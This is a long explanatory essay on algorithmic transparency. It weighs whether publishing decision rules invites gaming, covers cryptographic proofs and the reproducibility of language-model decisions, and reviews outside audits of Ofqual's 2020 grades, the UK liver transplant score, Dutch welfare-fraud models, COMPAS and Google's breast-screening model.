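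Ghalme and colleagues also prove a condition under which publishing must win. Let *E* be the group of people who get a different result depending on whether they respond to the real rule or to their estimate of it. The proof runs like this:

1. Everyone in *E* gets approval if the lender publishes and a refusal if it doesn't.
2. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each qualified person in *E*, and removes one for each unqualified person.
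3. The published rule would have wrongly approved those unqualified people, so they can't outnumber its errors.
4. So secrecy adds more errors than it removes whenever *E*'s share of the population is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

For example, suppose the published rule misclassifies 5% of applicants and *E* contains 16% of all applicants. At most 5% of applicants are unqualified people whom secrecy keeps out, so at least 11% are qualified people whom it turns away. Publishing the rule would cut the error rate by at least six percentage points.

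To test whether this could matter in practice, the researchers simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant could learn from only a few other people's results, and still about 4 points when they could learn from 4,096, far more than anyone's circle of friends. When applicants had few examples to learn from, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified people it would have approved under a published rule. Well-connected applicants did better. One simulated user would have got a loan on her true details, but because nearly all her contacts had been turned down, she changed her details and was refused.

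The comparison is a little unfair to secrecy, because the lender sets its rule for applicants who game precisely and then hides the information they would need to do so. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the lender could adjust its rule if it knew how applicants would guess. They also found cases where secrecy works better. Their result is a good reason for a lender not to assume that a gaming-resistant rule works equally well in secret, but it doesn't show that publishing is generally better.

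*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) identifies another way that an organisation can gain from publishing its algorithm. In the paper's model, a firm hires people using two features. One, such as education, makes people more productive. The other, such as wearing glasses, only correlates with talent and is very easy to fake.

This invented case meets the model's conditions. A firm offers $6,000 for a short contract, and 100 people apply. Fifty are talented and would produce $10,000 of work each, while the other fifty would produce nothing. A training course adds $3,000 to anyone's output, but it costs talented people $5,000 in money and effort, and the others $7,000. The firm can't observe talent, but it knows from past data that 80% of talented people wear glasses and only 20% of the others do.

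If the firm keeps its use of glasses secret, one stable outcome is that it hires the 50 people who wear them, 40 of whom are talented, and makes $100,000. Talented people don't take the course, because they already have an 80% chance of a job. If the firm publishes its rule, everyone wears glasses. Hiring at random would lose money, so the firm hires only people who have taken the course. Only the talented applicants take it, because it would cost the others more than the job pays. The firm's profit rises to $350,000.

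Together, the applicants lose the $250,000 that the firm gains. A talented applicant's average gain falls from $4,800 to $1,000, and the other fifty lose their one-in-five chance of a job. Wang and colleagues found that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, the applicants would prefer secrecy, though under some conditions both sides gain from publication.

This result challenges the assumption that disclosure is good for affected people. But it holds only if some feature really makes people more productive, talented people can acquire that feature more easily, and applicants have no idea what the hidden feature is. These conditions could hold in hiring, but they fit a benefits agency poorly because it isn't trying to find the most productive claimants.

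### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how much harm disclosure does when real people game an algorithm, using 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that set credit limits from data on how people use their phones, and these lenders face gaming. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

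Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people small rewards instead. It recorded more than 1,000 facts about each person's phone use, such as how many texts they sent. In the first stage, the researchers measured how easily people could change each behaviour. A participant might get 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week, up to 250 shillings. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones.

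The researchers assumed that each extra unit of change costs more than the last, so that changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*cd*². If the rule pays *b* per unit, people gain the most by changing the behaviour by *b*/*c*. A standard rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With *c* at about 0.035 for texts, the model predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The same rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call, but *c* is 0.48 for calls, so the model predicts a change of only 1.3 calls.

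If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the researchers could subtract that amount, much as the lender did by raising its threshold. But people differ, and the rule can't identify who has changed most. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Their gaming-resistant rules therefore gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. The resistant rule for income cut the deduction to 0.107 cents for each text sent and ignored incoming texts.

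In the second stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, say, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard or a resistant rule, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret. The disclosure, described in the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), gave the formula in plain words, such as "plus 5 Ksh. for every 10 calls you make". Participants could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn them. The researchers rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals.

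The table shows the typical error in payments, in dollars, across all the characteristics that the app tried to guess. (It is the root mean squared error, which counts large errors more heavily.)

| | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Gaming-resistant rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, disclosing it raised the error by 23%, while switching to the resistant rule and disclosing that rule raised the error by only 9.3%. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put the latter increase at about 8%. Based on the figures in the table, disclosing the resistant rule rather than keeping it secret raised the error by about 11%. The estimates are imprecise, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points for the 9.3% figure. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was small enough to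 be due to chance.

People in the secret group also tried to game the rules, but not very successfully. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% for people who had seen the rule. Many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from noise, but the pattern is what one would expect if the secret group were guessing.

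This is much better evidence than a simulation, because the money and the behaviour were real. But the stakes were small and the rules used at most three behaviours. The app was also poor at guessing to begin with, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores. Secrecy was better than most lenders could hope for, because nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later took part in a secret round for it. That probably makes disclosure look worse than it would be for a lender whose rule is already leaking. The small stakes have the opposite effect, because a real loan would give people much more reason to game the rule.

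### Which rules people can game

The Kenyan app was close to a worst case, because it judged people by things like texts, which have little to do with income and take seconds to send. Many rules aren't like this. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game only a narrow range of algorithms, even after substantial disclosure. They judge the risk by three things:

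- how closely the features in the rule are tied to what the organisation really cares about
- how easily people can change those features
- whether the changes lead to wrong decisions

The last test matters because some responses to a published rule are good for everybody. The PSA, for example, counts missed court hearings. A defendant who learns this and so attends the next hearing improves a future score, but also does what the court wants. Cofone and Strandburg don't count this as harmful gaming, and they make the same exception for people who change their behaviour to correct an algorithm's mistake about them. Their later work, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), builds a disclosure test on a similar definition.

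In most settings people can't alter the data directly, so they can game an algorithm only by changing the behaviour that the data record. That is hard if the algorithm combines hundreds of features in complicated ways. Even when full disclosure would be risky, an organisation can usually disclose something. For instance, a lender could publish its error rates without revealing how to raise a score.

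Cofone and Strandburg also point out that organisations choose how gameable their algorithms are. A lender that relies on an easily gamed feature can keep it secret or replace it with a better one. Secrecy often costs the lender less, even when replacing the feature would be better for society. (Trade secrecy is a separate reason for withholding a rule.) So when an organisation claims that disclosure would lead to gaming, the rule itself may need improving.

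Some rules, however, fail all three tests. If a tax agency published the exact pattern of deductions that triggers an audit, a cheat could avoid it and go on cheating. The agency would find it hard to replace the pattern with something cheats couldn't change, because they fill in the forms. The gaming argument against disclosure is strongest here, and outsiders need some other way to check what the agency does.

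### Checking a rule that stays secret

If the tax agency keeps its rule to itself, taxpayers can't tell whether it treats everyone by the same rule or makes up a new one for people it dislikes. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a solution in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article. It lets the agency prove that it followed a fixed rule without revealing the rule. A simplified version works like this:

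1. Before it decides any cases, the agency combines the rule with a long random key and runs both through a one-way mathematical function. It publishes the short string that comes out. This is a *commitment*. The agency can't later find a different rule that fits the string, and outsiders can't work back from the string to the rule.
2. The agency applies the rule to each person's data. It publishes commitments to the data and the result as well, each with its own key.
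3. For each decision, the agency publishes a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result.
4. The agency gives each person the keys to their own data and result. They can confirm that the data are right, and anyone can run a program that checks the proof.
5. If there is a dispute about the rule itself, a court can order the agency to hand over the rule and its key. The court can then confirm that this is the rule the agency committed to at the start.

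The random key in the first step keeps outsiders from finding the rule by trial and error. Suppose the rule is just "audit anyone who claims more than $8,000 in expenses". Without a key, an outsider could run every threshold from $1 to $100,000 through the function and see which one produced the published string.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So after 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but has no idea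 which is red. In a proof about an algorithm, the agency turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the checker tests them at random points where a false claim would almost certainly show up.

Kroll and colleagues also discuss decisions that involve chance, such as the US lottery for diversity visas. In 2011 the State Department had to throw out the lottery's results because a programming error had drawn most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days of a month-long application period. To make a lottery checkable, the agency can commit to a secret random number in advance and later combine it with a number drawn in public. Nobody can then steer the outcome, and anyone can check that the agency used the combined number.

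These proofs show that the agency followed its rule, but not that the decision was right. In the earlier example of the clerk's mistake, a proof would only confirm that the PSA score followed from the wrong entry. An agency can also prove that it followed an unfair rule. It can prove some other facts about a hidden rule, such as that it never uses an applicant's race, but somebody has to think of each fact and define it precisely.

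The other limit is that a proof takes far more computing than the decision it covers. This hardly matters for a short scoring formula, but a large machine-learning model may perform billions of calculations for one result. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues presented zkLLM, which could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion learned weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, Wenjie Qu and colleagues cut the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. Another 2025 system, zkPyTorch, reportedly took about 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) produced by an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours, though more hardware would shorten this time.

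Most of these proof systems also have to round the model's numbers for the algebra to work, and the rounded model can occasionally give a different answer from the original. The proofs therefore apply to an organisation's real decisions only if it uses the rounded model to make them.

A person who receives a single explanation remotely cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true, so they have to take it on trust unless they have a proof or some other outside check.

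### Repeating a decision made by a language model

Replicable disclosure raises new problems when an organisation decides with a large language model that another company hosts. An employer might, for example, send job applications to such a model and ask which candidates to interview. Publishing the question isn't enough to let an outsider repeat the decision. They would also need:

- the exact version of the model, since one product name can cover many versions
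- the complete prompt, including any standing instructions and any documents that the employer's software added
- the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token
- the step that turns the model's text into a decision

The sampling settings matter because a language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model gives "interview" a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%, and the software draws at random in those proportions. Two candidates with identical applications would then get different results 48% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so both candidates should get an interview.

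Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depended on how many requests the server was processing together. A tiny difference in the total can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order the same, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

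All 1,000 original answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a one-word verdict should be more repeatable than an essay. But many models now write a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, which gives their answers many chances to diverge. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of chips and how many requests they processed together.

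An auditor may have to accept less than an exact match. Running the same application 100 times would show how often the model rejects it. Being rejected in 98 runs is very different for the candidate from being rejected in 55, but an auditor can't distinguish the two from a single run. An employer could publish this rejection rate for a set of test cases, or run every borderline case several times before deciding.

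Silent updates are a harder problem, because a hosting company can change a model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name, and the employer may not notice. Sometimes the company doesn't notice at first either. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three faults in its systems had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. An employer's records of the model version, prompt and settings would not have shown this.

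Hosting companies also retire old versions. If a rejected candidate complains a year later, the model used to reject them may no longer be available to anyone outside the hosting company. The employer can keep the original input and output, but without the model, it can't test whether a small change to the application would have altered the result, and neither can the candidate or an outside auditor.

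An organisation can avoid most of this by using a model whose weights are public. It can store a copy, publish a commitment to the file, and run the model on its own machines. Renting the same model from a host is less safe. Irena Gao and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. For 11 of the 31, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. One possible reason is that a host compressed the model to save money. The customer could ask the host to prove each answer cryptographically, but this takes 150 seconds a token, so few hosts are likely to agree.

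## Audits that re-ran a disclosed algorithm

Public bodies in Britain and the Netherlands have released enough detail for outsiders to work through an algorithm or run it themselves. These cases help test whether publishing a method lets outsiders find mistakes. Colorado's benefits code can't be used to test this, because nobody outside had access to it. The outsiders in Britain and the Netherlands found real faults, though in several cases someone inside had noticed the same fault first.

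### England's school grades in 2020

In summer 2020, England cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades another way. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in every subject. The education secretary wanted results to follow "a similar profile to that in previous years", according to Economics Observatory. The teachers' grades were much too high for that, so Ofqual replaced many of them with grades from a formula.

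It published the method on results day, 13 August, in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), which runs to 319 pages. For any one grade, subject and school, the core of the method simplifies to:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*P* is the share of this year's pupils who will get the grade, and *C* is the share who got it at that school in recent years. *q* is the share expected to get it this year based on the pupils' earlier exam results, and *p* is the same estimate for past pupils. *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

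Suppose 20% of a school's past history pupils got an A or better, when their earlier results suggested 25%. This year's class of 20 has better earlier results, which suggest 30%. If Ofqual has everyone's results, the formula gives 20 + (30 − 25) = 25%, or five pupils. The five whom the teacher ranked highest get at least an A. If the teacher submitted eight As, the pupils ranked sixth to eighth drop to a B, however good they are. (This leaves out a later step that adjusted grades nationally.)

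The formula had trouble grading a brilliant pupil at a school that rarely had one. Ofqual knew this, and its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes an analysis, made before results day, that looked for "extremely able students attending centres with more average intakes".

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few pupils' results are a poor guide to how the next few will do. It let teachers' grades stand in classes of up to about five, blended them with the formula's grades in classes of up to about 15, and used only the formula in larger classes. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that a pupil in a class of four kept a teacher's generous grade while a pupil in a class of 24 did not. Private schools have more small classes, and by Ofqual's figures their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points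 at comprehensives. The small-class rule probably explains only part of that difference.

Even specialists found the details hard to follow. FFT Education Datalab, a group that analyses school data, at first concluded in *A level results 2020* (2020) that one step in the handling of small-entry subjects worked against larger schools. It corrected this on 17 August, four days after Ofqual published the method. A reader commenting on the group's explanation of the grade calculation pointed out that only 338 of 1,400 independent schools had taken part in the earlier tests in one of the relevant years. The reader estimated that over 1,000 schools would therefore escape the adjustment for past results.

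Tom Haines, a computer scientist, spotted a problem with Ofqual's accuracy figures. Ofqual had tested its grading formula on 2019 pupils, for whom it had no teacher rankings, so it ranked them by their actual exam marks. No teacher could rank pupils that well, so the formula must have been less accurate in 2020 than the test suggested.

These findings were useful but came too late to improve the formula. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two of its fellows as advisers in April, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement and they refused.

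Significance (2020), the society's magazine, reports that Ofqual's process lowered almost 40% of the grades that schools had submitted. Head teachers protested within hours, and after four days Ofqual went back to the teachers' grades. The magazine also reports evidence that the formula disadvantaged schools whose pupils make unusually good progress. But the pupils and head teachers who forced the withdrawal didn't need the formula, because they could compare the grade a teacher had submitted with the grade the pupil received.

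Outsiders could not re-run the whole calculation because the pupils' records were private. A school could check its own classes, but not whether the formula had treated it worse than a nearby school.

### The UK's liver score

Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked UK patients for many of the livers donated after brain death. For each liver, it predicts how long every eligible patient would live with and without the transplant, and takes the difference. The patient with the largest difference gets the offer. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score.

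Both predictions stop at five years. A 30-year-old might live 40 years with a transplant and three without, while a 65-year-old might live 12 years with one and one year without. The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. With the five-year limit, the younger patient's gain counts as two years and the older patient's as four, so the older patient gets the liver.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group made this objection in 2015, before the scheme began. The group needed to know only that the score counted five years, not what the weights were. The developers had chosen five years because longer records weren't readily available.

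The weights are also public, though not easy to find. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper for an advisory committee, lists them as hazard ratios, which show how much a factor raises or lowers the rate at which patients die or become too ill for a transplant. In the waiting-list model for patients without cancer, the ratio for age is 0.85. Read alone, this would mean that older patients are at less risk while they wait. But the paper warns against reading a ratio alone when its factor is also combined with others in the formula. To find out how the score affects older patients, one therefore has to calculate it using complete patient profiles.

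*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) added liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and recalculated their scores. The score now predicted that they would survive longer without a transplant, so their chance of an offer fell. In reality, patients with cancer were 58% more likely than those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Narayanan and colleagues trace the fault to separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different groups of people. The weights in each model look reasonable, and the implausible result appears only when both models score the same patient.

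In 2024, a larger group that included the same five researchers studied the effect of age. They used synthetic data and the records of patients whom an Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed over two decades. The older and younger patients were equally ill by standard measures but received very different scores.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
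| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all the difference comes from the first row. Five years is about 1,826 days, so with a transplant almost everyone comes close to the maximum, and the decades a younger patient might live after that don't count.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old affected by the score, found out by accident that it existed, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2023. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator that one of the researchers, the surgeon Ewen Harrison, had built with his team, and saw for herself how the score treated people her age. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority. NHS Blood and Transplant disputed similar claims about people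 under 40, saying that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes.

An evaluation of the liver transplant score's first two years, whose abstract Children's Liver Disease Foundation reproduces, found that fewer people died while waiting and that survival after transplants didn't get worse. But TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* relays a BBC report that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than the over-60s. Both findings can be true. Re-running the formula can show this trade-off but can't settle whether it is a good one, which is a moral question.

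The outside audits were not entirely independent of NHS Blood and Transplant. The organisation had raised concerns in its own monitoring about how few cancer patients were getting offers, and in November 2019 its advisers agreed to set up a group to investigate. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, was a member. The new estimates took effect in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared in print.

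NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* also records a fault that nobody could have found by reading the formula. In September 2019, an "unexpected and untested change" got into the live system during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days, it altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver.

Work on the age problem has gone more slowly. In April 2025 seven patient organisations signed a joint response to an official review of the scheme (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They asked for the age weighting to be reconsidered and complained that the weight of each factor "is not clear", although the methods paper had published the hazard ratios more than three years earlier. According to Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025), the review was complete by December 2025 and Rowe was to help lead the changes.

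### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. An investigator might go through someone's bank statements, or visit their home and count the toothbrushes.

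Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with *WIRED*, spent nearly two years getting the materials. The city first released the code it had used to train the model, a list of the variables and its own evaluations. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model, which consisted of 500 decision trees. Citing privacy, it refused to release the training data and instead sent charts summarising each variable. The file behind the charts contained the individual rows of training data, without names. Judging from the published percentages, they covered about 12,700 people. The city later confirmed that it had released the rows by accident.

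The reporters ran the model on two copies of real people's data, with everyone set to male in one copy and female in the other. Nothing else differed, so any gap in the scores had to come from the model's use of gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. Poor Dutch made people 2.2 times as likely as good Dutch did to score in that group. When the reporters changed several facts at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

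Some faults could be found without an experiment. Age affected the scores more than any other variable, and young people scored higher, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Many people had the code 0 in the variable for language, and city officials admitted they didn't understand that code. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks uncovered some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, which suggests a hit rate of around 32% for the model.

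The city left a big gap in its disclosure by withholding the labels that recorded who had broken the rules. Without them, the reporters couldn't tell whether women with high scores were more often innocent than men with the same scores. A higher flagging rate might reflect real differences in rule-breaking or the city's past choices about whom to investigate, and the model and its inputs aren't enough to tell which.

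Rotterdam accepted the overall findings, but it had stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists published their numerical analysis of it. The *WIRED* story, as carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, attributes the decision to government-backed auditors, who had found that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked bias. Rotterdam also told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it couldn't remove.

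### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In January 2023, Amsterdam released the code and documents for a similar model almost as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked for them. The model was still in development. It used a type of algorithm designed to be easy to inspect and only 15 facts, none of which was a person's gender or ethnic background.

This time the reporters got the outcomes as well, in a roundabout way. Data protection law stopped the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters designed tests, the city ran them, and it sent back totals. The results, which came out in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, include these figures for the original model:

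| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag was more likely to be right when the applicant wasn't Dutch. Yet a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate was far more likely to get one. Both things can happen together because the city's staff had judged more of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating: the percentages imply about 60%, against 47% for Dutch applicants. (Those judgements were themselves partly subjective, as the city admitted.)

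The city chose to even out the second row by giving some past cases more weight in training and others less. On past data, this nearly closed the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, but Lighthouse Reports found that it made matters worse for full-time parents. When the city tried the corrected model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also mostly increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. The city dropped the model that November.

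Here, too, the organisation found the main problem itself. The journalists added a public account and compared results across several definitions of fairness, while the city had focused on one. They had to rely on the city's calculations, and when the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce the earlier results. Still, this method is a practical way to audit outcomes without publishing anyone's welfare file.

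### COMPAS: outcomes without a formula

The best-known dispute over a risk score involved the same conflict between measures of fairness. US courts use the score, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner, then called Northpointe, kept the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years.

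Of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9% had received a medium or high score, against 23.5% of the white defendants. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) describes this as nearly twice the rate of wrong flags. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of the Black defendants with such a score reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants. The last two rows of the Amsterdam table show the same two measures. When two groups have different reoffending rates, no imperfect score can equalise both measures except in unusual cases, so publishing the formula wouldn't have settled this part of the dispute.

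Disclosing the formula would also have helped with ProPublica's regression, a statistical model used to separate the effects of several factors. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a raised score than white defendants of similar age, sex and record. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that this result depended on a wrong assumption about how the hidden formula uses age.

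Suppose, for example, that a score ignores race and gives 8 points to an 18-year-old and 6 to a 24-year-old. An analyst who groups everyone under 25 together will treat these two as the same age. If the Black defendants in that group are mostly 18 and the white defendants mostly 24, the analyst will find a gap of nearly 2 points and attribute it to race. In Broward County, Black defendants were younger on average than white defendants.

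Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the formula from the scores and found little sign that it used race except through age and criminal history. They couldn't prove this because they didn't have all the inputs. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* describes a similar effort by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin, who attributed roughly 60% of the COMPAS violence score to age, with scores falling steeply between 18 and 30. Experts spent years estimating what the company could have settled with one page. Their findings don't affect the 44.9% and 23.5% figures, which were calculated directly from scores and arrests, but the formula would help explain why the groups' scores differ.

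ProPublica published its data, which let other people check its audit. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing mistake that kept too many reoffenders in the sample and inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects Northpointe's preferred measure but not the widely reported rates of wrong flags. Many researchers had already used the dataset without noticing the mistake.

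Secrecy is a bigger problem for an individual defendant. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes the case of Mr Rodríguez, whom New York denied parole because of a faulty COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer in his assessment, but without the weights he couldn't show how much it had changed his score. A defendant with a PSA report could have calculated this in a minute, because the PSA's weights are public.

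### Google's breast-screening model

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, mostly at Google, reported in *Nature* that their AI system read mammograms better than radiologists. On US scans it cut missed cancers by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 5.7. The paper described the method but did not include the code or the trained model, because the code relied heavily on Google's internal software and hardware.

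That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied in the same journal that nobody could reproduce the work from the description. The system combined three neural networks, and Google's paper left out the learning rate and the length of training for two of them. The learning rate controls how much a network adjusts after each batch of examples. Small changes in such settings can produce a noticeably different model, so a team that got worse results wouldn't know whether Google's claim was wrong or they had guessed the settings wrong.

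Google answered with an addendum giving more detail about the model's training. It still withheld the code and the model, arguing that releasing a medical tool without regulatory oversight carried risks. It also couldn't share all the patient data because some of it belonged to hospitals.

The critics had asked for the information needed to rebuild the system, but a hospital deciding whether to trust it only needs to test it, which doesn't require the training settings. The hospital needs the trained model, or at least the model's results on the hospital's own scans, and records of which patients turned out to have cancer. Rotterdam's reporters had the finished model, so they didn't need to train a new one.

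### What each finding took

| Case | What the main finding needed | Who found it | How long it took | Part played by affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | The published method | Academics and school-data analysts | Days | Protested, and forced the withdrawal |
| Liver score and age | The five-year limit; later the formula and patient records | A patient group, then doctors | Three years *before* launch; six years after it | Warned first; one used a calculator |
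| Rotterdam | The trained model and realistic inputs | Data journalists | Nearly two years for access | Interviews shaped the profiles tested |
| Amsterdam | Outcomes, as totals | City staff, then data journalists | Eight months of tests | An advisory council had objected |
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests | Data journalists | Four more years for a published challenge on age | Supplied the data, without being asked |
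| Breast screening | A close reading of the paper | Academics | Nine months | None |

Publishing more technical detail doesn't reliably reveal more. Auditors have to run a model to test whether it treats two similar people differently, and they need data on outcomes to measure how often it's wrong. ProPublica had outcomes for COMPAS but not the model, while Lighthouse Reports had Rotterdam's model but no outcomes, so each could answer only one of these questions. Source code alone revealed little in any of these cases, although it did show that Rotterdam had written a script to test for bias, which the city confirmed it never used.

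A patient group noticed the problem with the liver score from one plain statement of what the score predicted, years before anyone ran a simulation. Narayanan and colleagues criticize public communications about the score for dwelling on the list of inputs, when what an algorithm aims to predict often matters more for fairness. An agency could publish what its algorithm predicts in one sentence, with no risk that people would use the information to game it.

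Almost everything else required people with statistical training and months to spare. No affected person in these cases re-ran an algorithm unaided. Meredith came closest, and she could do it because a surgeon had already turned the formula into a web page where patients could type in numbers. Building a page like that seems a better use of a few weeks' work than writing another technical appendix.

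Outside audits have a weaker record of getting algorithms fixed. Protest ended the use of the school grading algorithm, and internal monitoring prompted the fix for liver patients with cancer. Both Dutch cities had abandoned their models before the journalists published. Outside work may yet change how the liver score treats age, and one of the score's critics is now helping to run the implementation. Organisations may act sooner when they expect outsiders to look, as Amsterdam perhaps did, but these cases can't show that.

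### Audits that nobody hears about

All of these audits found problems, which is a reason to be careful about generalizing from them. If researchers examined 100 public algorithms, found serious faults in ten and wrote up only those, a reader of the ten reports would wrongly conclude that every public algorithm is broken.

Which algorithms get audited depends first on which ones agencies disclose. Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 requests for information across a dozen countries, and Lighthouse Reports (2023) explains that it chose Rotterdam because the city gave it access, not because the system was especially novel. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, observes that most municipalities are less forthcoming. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for old versions of the family-benefits agency's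 risk score, but the agency withheld the current version on the ground that claimants might use it to cheat.

It's hard to say how refusals to disclose skew the audit findings. Agencies with something to hide may refuse, in which case the algorithms outsiders never see are worse than Rotterdam's. Or the refusals may come mostly from cautious lawyers and overworked staff, and have nothing to do with the quality of the models. Amsterdam opened its files because it was proud of its work, but its model still failed.

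The Bernalillo County study of the PSA found no significant difference in accuracy by race. It is one of a series of routine validation studies. Researchers publish these whatever they find, so these studies are a much better guide to how often algorithms go wrong than investigations that began with a suspicion. For most algorithms that governments use, nobody has published either kind of study.

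## Experiments on what non-experts understand

Nearly everyone who analyzed the algorithms in those audits was a specialist, but the people affected by automated decisions usually aren't, and they may spend only a few minutes on a disclosure. Researchers can test what these readers learn by giving different people different explanations of the same algorithm and comparing how well they understand it.

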